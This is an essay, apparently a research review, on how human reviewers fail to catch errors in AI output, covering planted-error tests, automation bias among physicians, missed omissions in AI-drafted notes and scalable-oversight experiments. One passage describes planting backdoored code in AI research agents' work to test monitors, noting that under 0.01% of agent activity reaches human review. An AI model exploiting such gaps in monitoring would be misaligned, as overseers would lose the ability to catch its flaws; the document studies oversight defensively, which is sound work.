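Suppose people reviewing 1,000 of an AI system's outputs missed errors at the same rates as in the tool experiment. If half of the outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 465 errors and miss 35. If the system improves until only 1% are wrong, they catch seven and miss three. Users are much better off with the improved system, but its developers get seven corrections instead of 465. And a company that assumed its reviewers still caught 93% of errors would expect them to miss fewer than one.

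"Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error," Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. But reading a loan document or a piece of code differs from searching a picture, and rarity can also have the opposite effect. When people sort cases into categories and never learn whether they were right, they may start to include milder cases in a category as its members become rare. Reviewers of a very accurate AI system might then object to trivial things.

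Feedback seems to make a large difference. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger rise in the threshold in studies where participants learned after every answer whether they were right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Most people who review AI output get no such feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. But radiologists seldom learn right away whether they were correct, and Evans and colleagues still found that they missed more cancers in daily practice.

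### Long shifts are a separate problem

People also miss more the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They detected fewer jumps after the first half hour, although the jumps were no rarer.

Vigilance experiments typically use brief signals that a person can miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, the image stays visible until the expert chooses to move on. Most AI output also stays on the screen, although an agent can act while nobody is watching.

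The two problems need different remedies. A break can restore attention, but a well-rested reviewer may still miss rare errors. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were very unlikely to be tired.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports plant false threats to measure how many their screeners catch. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately displays a message that the threat was not real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require airports to use TIP, and that it helps them identify screeners who miss too many threats. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score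 falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

Planted errors are known mistakes that someone inserts into a reviewer's workload, and the score is the share that the reviewer catches. Catching one requires looking, noticing and reporting, so a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong. The score also doesn't directly measure how well reviewers catch real threats, because nobody knows how many of those got through.

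It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But airports that adopt TIP may improve their training or equipment at the same time, which could also raise detection rates. Outsiders can't easily check TIP's effect, because its performance data are classified and the rate at which the software inserts threats is security-sensitive.

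Becker and colleagues therefore tested the idea in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among misshapen Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays.

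The plants mostly helped students find targets that resembled them. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted letter was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os, and the reverse held when every plant was an O. In a later experiment, 80% of the plants were one letter and 20% were the other. Students found 78.9% of the more commonly planted letter, up from 70.5% without plants. They found 69.9% of the other letter, up from 66.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

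Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at objects that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. They did not look at more objects when there were plants. Plants improved detection even if students got no feedback on them, so they appear to help mainly by making a target seem more common. Students who got feedback found more targets overall, but their advantage was not reliably larger in the part of the experiment with plants, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

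*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported less encouraging results when it compared inserted cases with double screening, in which two people read each image. In one experiment, inserting cases raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. People had lowered their threshold for reporting cancer without getting better at telling it from healthy tissue, and the researchers did not recommend a clinical trial. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise in false alarms, but their task was very unlikely to produce one because people rarely mistake an L for a T.

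Lowering the threshold can still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, but in AI review it also leads to more overcorrection.

### Planted errors in AI output

Consultants and researchers now recommend the same method for AI. American Banker reported in June 2026 that Leigh Coney, a consultant at WorkWise Solutions, advised companies to occasionally insert errors into AI output, track whether reviewers find them and share the results anonymously with the team. Banks seem aware of the problem. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, the most common answer for the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework was reviewers' deference to algorithms, which 34% chose.

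*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies whose AI agents do AI research plant flaws, such as code with a backdoor, throughout the agents' work and count how many neither the AI monitors nor the staff notice. Less than 0.01% of agent activity now reaches dedicated human safety review, so almost every flaw that the monitors missed would also escape those reviewers. If the companies instead handed every planted flaw to a person, the test would not detect this problem.

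These are only recommendations. I found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that tested whether planting errors makes people catch more of an AI system's real mistakes. Researchers have planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but those measurements don't show whether the planting improves detection of real mistakes.

The size of the planted errors affects the result of such a measurement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An organisation could therefore raise its reviewers' score just by planting bigger errors.

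### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

Planted errors also give a rough idea of how many real ones got through. Suppose a company plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 24, a catch rate of 60%. With so few plants, luck matters a great deal. An approximate 95% interval for the catch rate is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 40) = 0.60 ± 0.15

or 45% to 75%. Over the same period, the reviewers flag 30 real errors, and someone confirms that all 30 are genuine. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, then

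real errors ≈ 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50

and about 20 got through. At the two ends of the interval the total would be 40 or 67, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from 10 to 37. Even that range is too narrow, since the number of real errors they happened to flag is also partly luck. It would take 160 plants to halve the width of the interval for the catch rate.

Planting errors can also change the catch rate. If the 50 real errors are spread over 5,000 outputs, 1% of the outputs are wrong. Adding 40 plants raises this to almost 1.8%, which may make reviewers more alert. Evans and colleagues avoided this by inserting their 100 mammograms over nine months. A company that wants to know how its reviewers normally perform also has to add its plants slowly. If it plans to keep planting errors permanently, it needs to know the higher catch rate instead.

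### Comparing two reviewers

A company can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same outputs independently. Suppose Ana finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, so he seems to catch about 60% of errors. If his 24 are 60% of the total, there are 40 errors:

total errors ≈ 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, which leaves about four that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a later catch.

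The calculation assumes that an error Ana misses is no harder than any other for Ben to find. That is unlikely if both have seen the same AI suggestion. Suppose there are really 60 errors, and the AI has defended 20 of them so convincingly that neither reviewer objects. Of the other 40, Ana catches 75% and Ben 60%, independently. On average, Ana would find 30 and Ben 24, with 18 in common. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is again 40, but both would miss 24 errors instead of four.

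Anything that makes the same errors hard for both reviewers makes their findings overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate comes out too low. The same happens if the reviewers discuss their findings before writing them down. Hiding the AI's suggestion from one reviewer should help, but it won't reveal errors that are hard for everyone.

Planted errors can reveal some of the errors that every reviewer misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. Comparing the systems' findings could not have identified these seven, which Litvak knew about only because he had planted them.

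### Objections to planting errors

The most serious objection is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that TIP images sometimes look unrealistic, so a screener could recognise that an image is fake without recognising the threat. A false sentence inserted into fluent AI text may stand out in the same way, and the test would then overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Litvak acknowledges that he doesn't know how the errors he planted compare with those in real papers. A company could reuse mistakes that its AI system really made, but it only knows about the ones somebody noticed, which are probably easier to find.

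Planting errors takes time, though less than having everyone's work checked twice. If a review takes three minutes, 40 plants take up two hours of reviewers' time, whereas a second review of 5,000 outputs takes 250 hours. Preparing good plants takes longer. Someone also has to remove the ones that reviewers miss, since a planted mistake in a patient's prescription can do harm that a false image of a gun can't. Companies that train their AI systems on reviewers' corrections also have to mark the plants in their records, or the developers will count them as the system's own errors.

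Reviewers may also learn to look for the planted errors in particular. Becker and colleagues' students did something like this when they looked first at shapes that resembled the planted letter. Varying the planted errors should help, and they should include missing information as well as false statements. Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could plant every kind of threat often enough. They suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might make people better at noticing weapons in general, but nobody has shown that it does.

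Finally, reviewers who know a test is coming can do well by objecting to everything. A reviewer who rejects all 5,000 outputs catches all 40 planted errors, but the rejections don't help anyone tell good outputs from bad ones. A company that scores its reviewers on planted errors therefore also has to count their false alarms.

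## Physicians working with an AI that gets worse

Planted errors show whether reviewers catch individual mistakes. Reviewers may also have to notice that a system they have relied on for months has started to fail, perhaps after a faulty update or because a hospital now treats different patients. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether physicians would notice.

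The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. Eleven were experienced physicians, 19 were residents (doctors who work under supervision) and 18 were final-year medical students. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and see two kinds of graph of the sound. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in earlier tests as 96%, but the researchers had edited the advice by hand to control how often it was wrong.

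The AI became less reliable over four blocks of ten recordings. Every block contained five normal and five abnormal sounds, and all participants went through the blocks in the same order.

| Block | Share of advice that was right | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the graphs also came from different recordings than the sounds, as a further sign that something was wrong with the system.

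A random half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers expected this cognitive forcing to help participants catch bad advice.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They could have avoided this by ignoring the AI. The group that answered first did not get measurably worse at classifying the sounds unaided, so tiredness and harder recordings probably account for little of the drop.

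Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if physicians with an AI do better than the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than physicians alone. The participants did worse than the AI when it was 90% reliable, and worse than unaided physicians in every later block.

### Overriding the AI without reporting it

All the AI's advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer meant overriding the AI. Participants overrode it in 280 of their 480 answers in that block, a catch rate of 58%, and accepted the wrong advice in the other 200.

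On average, then, each participant overrode the AI on almost six of the last ten recordings. Yet only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said that it had got worse. These counts are a little uncertain, because the two researchers who independently sorted the written answers agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. But participants' trust ratings fit the same pattern, falling only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which is still about neutral, although the AI had just been wrong on all ten recordings.

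This gap matters because a developer can't see that a physician has been misled and learns of a fault only if somebody reports it. Hospitals don't usually give physicians a questionnaire after every 40 patients, so a developer might well hear from even fewer than six physicians in 48.

Most participants did not warn that the AI had got worse, but their answers contained evidence of it. In the first block, 90% of the AI's advice and about 81% of the participants' answers were right. Participants must therefore have overridden the advice between 9% and 29% of the time, depending on how often they caught the AI's one mistake. In the last block they overrode it 58% of the time, at least twice as often. Such a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate, and software that compared physicians' decisions with the AI's advice could have detected it even if nobody had complained.

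Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect such failures, because they can track many cases at once. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives a real example. Outside researchers tested a model that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed the problem.

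### Why answering first did not help

In the last block, participants who answered before they saw the advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. That difference could be due to chance, since the published averages and their spread imply a 95% interval from about 27 points worse to two points better for answering first. A large benefit from answering first, known as cognitive forcing, is therefore unlikely in that block, but the study does not show that it does harm.

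The study of West Point cadets can't show whether answering first helps, because all of its participants did so.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in the initial answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block.

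Such self-doubt is reasonable for someone who believes that the AI is 96% accurate. When the AI and the physician disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they make their mistakes independently, then

P(AI right | disagreement) = r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p]

where r is the AI's accuracy and p is the physician's. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time (an invented value). With an AI that is 96% accurate, the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements, and the physician should usually give way. With an AI that is 50% accurate, it is right in only 25% of them. The best policy is to side with whoever is more accurate, so everything depends on knowing how accurate the AI is now.

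Answering first doesn't supply that knowledge, but it lets physicians count how often the AI disagrees with them. The physician in this example would expect about 2.7 disagreements in ten recordings with an AI that is 96% accurate. The averages for the experiment's four blocks would be 3, 4.5, 5 and 7.5. Someone who kept count might have become suspicious by the third block, although a bad run in so few recordings could also be luck. Participants had no such tally and dealt with one disagreement at a time, each of which could look like their own mistake.

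A physician who worked out what was happening in the last block could have scored 100% by doing the opposite of whatever the AI advised. Real systems rarely fail so completely. They are more likely to get somewhat worse, or to fail only for some patients, which would be harder to notice. The last block also combined wrong advice with mismatched graphs, so the researchers can't say which had more effect. Participants had no patient to examine and no blood pressure or medical history to check the advice against.

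### Planted errors in written cases

Physicians with more information also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unchanged. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other group.

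Three physicians, unaware of which advice each participant had received, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

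These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group had good advice. If physicians in both groups did equally well on cases with good advice, their first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, almost 29 points lower than with unchanged advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

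The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, as was half of the advice in the heart-sound study. Physicians would be unlikely to keep using a tool they knew was this bad. A tool with fewer errors would mislead them less often, but they might miss a larger share of its errors, since people tend to overlook rare things.

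Physicians can also do worse by ignoring a good system. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Many of those with access evidently did not use the better advice available to them.

### How much experience protects

An experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 partly supports the expectation that senior physicians are harder to mislead. Radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, and some of the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez's review gives the share of mammograms they classified correctly.

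| Radiologists' experience | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. When the AI was right, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would not learn which of its radiologists could catch an error. Part of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with the AI, if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

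*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that problem because nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without the AI's markings. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the markings and only 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. But each percentage is based on just 30 readings, and experience made no difference to the results in the heart-sound study.

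Even physicians who judge a case correctly sometimes act on an AI's wrong estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents first put breast images into standard categories of suspicion and then recommended what to do for the patient. The AI's risk estimates were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had chosen the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate. Residents chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

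These residents appear to have seen what the image showed, but their recommendations didn't reflect it. A developer would see an objection to the AI's estimate if the software recorded the category they chose, but agreement if it recorded their recommendation.

### Feedback after every patient

The physicians in the heart-sound study never learned which of their answers were right. Feedback might have helped them notice that the AI was failing, but physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) received feedback after every patient and still struggled to learn that an AI's labels were wrong.

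In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

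Physicians generally trusted the labels and did not use the recoveries to correct them. Afterwards they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, although it contained no information. In a second experiment the drug didn't work for anyone, and the physicians did not realise this either.

Physicians' own decisions can make a useless label look right. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 15 of the others. These patient counts are invented, but the recovery rates come from the first experiment.

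| Label | Recoveries with the drug | Recoveries without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 16.8 of 24 | 1.2 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
| Less sensitive | 10.5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 13.5 of 30 |

On average, 60% of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 45% of the others. This difference arises only because the physician treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, though it matches what the AI seemed to predict. To discover the cause, the physician would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, which takes careful records and enough patients in all four categories. This is even harder in ordinary practice, because doctors can't withhold a promising drug from some patients just to test a label.

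This may have less to do with AI than with labels in general. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using a version of the task that did not attribute the classification to an AI. Neither version compared an AI's label with a human expert's. The disease and the drug were also fictional, so the physicians had no medical knowledge that could have contradicted the label. With a real drug, some of them might have recognized that the label was wrong.

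### A warning light for each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) returned to the written cases to test nudges as a remedy. A nudge changes how people see a choice without taking any option away. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, together with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was an average of scores from three language models from different families.

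The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points. The nudge may therefore have recovered about half of the loss, though the results aren't directly comparable because the two trials used different models and different physicians.

The traffic light probably succeeded partly because it showed physicians which recommendations to distrust. Cognitive forcing made physicians think harder about heart sounds but gave them no information about whether the AI was right. The tasks also differed. Someone who sees a warning next to a written diagnosis can go back to the symptoms and test results and look for the mistake, whereas a participant in the heart-sound study could only replay an ambiguous recording. The heart-sound participants had also heard that their AI was 96% accurate, a figure that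 became badly misleading as the experiment went on and that no later warning corrected.

The traffic light may also have worked because the three other models found the errors and the physicians believed them. Patients would still benefit, but the physicians would be deferring to the traffic light instead of ChatGPT, and would be no better protected when the light is green and the recommendation is wrong. This combination seems more likely outside the trial, because the researchers inserted the trial's errors on purpose, while the errors ChatGPT makes by itself may be ones that other language models tend to make too.

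The overall score doesn't show which explanation is right because it combines the flawed cases with the sound ones. Part of the gain could come from physicians accepting more of the good advice because the light was green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the improvement. A useful next trial would include some wrong recommendations with a green light and count how many physicians objected to them.

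The format of advice can help or harm even without a warning. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with advice from a language model in different formats. Their accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning gives readers more places to spot a mistake, while a list looks as though someone has already considered the alternatives.

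### Who corrects the notes

Physicians also review a great deal of text drafted by software, and here the evidence is more encouraging. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review cites this result in a passage about clinicians who edit and approve drafts, but most of the improvement came from professional editors of such notes.

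The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a 2018 study by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues of 217 notes that American physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, directly or indirectly. In one note, for example, the software replaced Rapamune, which suppresses the immune system, with the heart drug verapamil.

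| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of these errors by 91%, and physicians then halved what was left. The physicians had a harder task, since they were looking for rare errors that a professional had already missed, so the difference doesn't show that they are much worse reviewers. Half the notes also waited more than 23 hours for a signature, by which time the physician may have forgotten some details. But hospitals that replace the transcriptionist with a better AI model and keep only the physician's review can't count on a reduction from 63.6% to 7.8%.

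Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested review by physicians alone. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they redid the same notes by editing drafts from a language model. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

An audit found one invented item in the 50 drafts. The model had recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a catch rate of 83%, but with six people and one error, a rough 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same patient shortly before. Writing a full note first is a stronger form of cognitive forcing than giving a quick first answer, and it gave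 them specific facts to compare with the draft. In normal use they would not do this, because skipping that step is how the draft saves time.

Editing did not raise the notes' ratings for correctness. Other physicians, who did not know which version they were reading, gave the untouched drafts 4.45 out of 5, the edited notes 4.38 and the handwritten ones 4.20. The gap between drafts and edited notes is tiny, and the raters agreed only weakly with each other, but it suggests that some edits made correct text worse, in the same notes from which most physicians had removed a real error.

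### What nobody sees is missing

Reviewers find it easier to notice a false statement than a missing one. A physician only had to read the sentence about the invented splint and know it was false, but spotting an omission requires remembering something the draft doesn't mention. The audit of the Seoul drafts found six omissions. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those six cases, 21 left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the missing details were not very important, which may be right, but it also shows how easily people leave the same things out.

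Omissions also appear to survive review in Zhou and colleagues' notes. Deleted words made up 34.7% of errors in the software's drafts and 40.5% of those in the signed notes. One physician had dictated an order for the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The order in the signed note was therefore for an opioid every four hours, whether or not the patient needed it.

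Newer systems, called ambient scribes, listen to the whole consultation and write a summary of it. A summary has to leave some things out, so a reviewer can't tell from the note alone whether an omitted detail was filtered out or missed. O'Kane and colleagues cite findings that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained invented content and 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts contained something relevant that the note omitted.

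Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed British general practitioners in August 2025, including 141 who used ambient AI scribes. Of those users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Some of the doctors who rarely make corrections may have simple consultations that the scribe handles well, and others may not be reading closely. The survey can't separate the two groups, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed.

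A developer who compares drafts with signed notes has the same problem. Physicians' edits give detailed feedback without anyone having to file a report. The Seoul physicians who deleted the splint, for example, would have shown the developer exactly what the model had invented. But the comparison treats everything a physician left alone as correct, so the oxycodone order would count as a sentence that the software got right and two people approved.

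## Evaluators judging answers they cannot check

Physicians can compare an AI's advice with their own medical knowledge, but many people have to judge AI answers in fields they know little about. Scalable oversight is research into how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Its methods usually have an AI help check the answers, for example by answering questions about its own work or by arguing both sides of a dispute.

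In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods on people who knew the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong.

### A chatbot that was right three times out of four

For the first study, the researchers hired 192 people online. Participants answered four hard two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own answer first, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers had tested the model on all the questions beforehand, and gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself.

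Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always choosing the model's original answer. The researchers counted 72 cases in which a participant was right but the model's original answer was wrong. The rest of the table can be calculated from that count and the overall score.

| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) | All 768 cases |
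|---|---|---|---|
| Participants right | about 473 (82%) | 72 (37.5%) | about 545 (71%) |
| Right if they had always followed the model | 576 (100%) | 0 | 576 (75%) |

Participants caught 37.5% of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones. Because right answers were three times as common, participants rejected about 103 right answers while catching 72 wrong ones.

They also became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The average shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 82% certainty when the model was right, and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

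The catch rate of 37.5% overstates how often participants caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was nothing to catch. In others, participants were right by luck or for reasons unrelated to the conversation. In the remaining 40 cases (21% of the 192), participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both. Some of the 103 lost answers may also have come from the model switching to a wrong answer during the conversation.

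Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group did better than the other when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. A possible bonus of £6 made no measurable difference.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

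The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they saw a long answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without other AI systems. Half of the freelancers also saw six questions GPT-4 suggested they look into.

The group with these suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%. Neither did better than GPT-4, despite roughly 16 hours of research per person. Ten other people who researched the same questions without AI also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, these high scores could be chance, but they show that some people could find most of the right answers online.

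Participants moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But research also made them more confident in its wrong answers, even in a later wave of the study that paid $15 for every correct answer. The suggested questions made people less willing to accept right answers and no less willing to accept wrong ones, possibly because many of the suggestions were poor. Experts judged that only 28 of the 72 suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

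Recchia and colleagues think that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Suppose a wrong answer contains five claims, one of them false, and a reviewer checks three at random. There is a 40% chance that all three are true. A reviewer who began 75% sure that the answer was right should then be about 88% sure:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 0.88

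In the other 60% of cases, the reviewer finds the false claim and should reject the answer. Averaged over all wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 35%. If it rises instead, people are probably checking the wrong claims, failing to recognise false ones or giving too much weight to evidence that supports the AI. The web may also contain the same mistake.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees for repeated checks on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 30% and 10% respectively, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time and three checks at most 6.4% of the time. But these limits must hold regardless of what has already been said in the conversation, and the AI's answers can influence what the person asks next. A reviewer who already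 believes the AI may choose checks that a false claim easily passes.

Recchia and colleagues also tried to use people's checking to improve the models. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant in the first study and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. The best conversation raised its score to 84.9%, but that participant had mostly got the model to reconsider its answer at length, which it might have done without a critic. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 72 records of research by the two best people in the second study. This worked no better than simply asking GPT-4o the questions.

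### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), was more encouraging. It used sandwiching, an approach proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge the result. Instead of using experts, Bowman and colleagues chose questions with known answers and checked the results against those.

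On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, people and the model each scored 57.2% alone. Together they scored 75.4%. People could have reached that score without examining any of the model's answers, so it doesn't show that they had learned to tell the good answers from the bad ones.

To see how, suppose that people either know an answer or guess. A guess is right a quarter of the time, so a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers:

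0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

Suppose they now answer those questions themselves and accept the model's answers to the rest. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, the results for 100 questions are roughly as follows.

| | Questions | Pair's right answers | Model's errors | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows the answer | 43 | 43 | 18 | 0 |
| The person defers | 57 | 32 | 25 | 25 |
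| All questions | 100 | 75 | 43 | 25 |

Without rounding, the rule gives 75.6%, almost exactly what the real pairs scored. Yet this person never criticised the model. They didn't need it for the 43 questions they could answer, so they never saw its 18 errors there, and they accepted all 25 of its errors on the others. A developer could find those 18 errors by comparing the person's answers with the model's, but they only concern things that people already know. The pair's advantage disappears as the model learns those things too.

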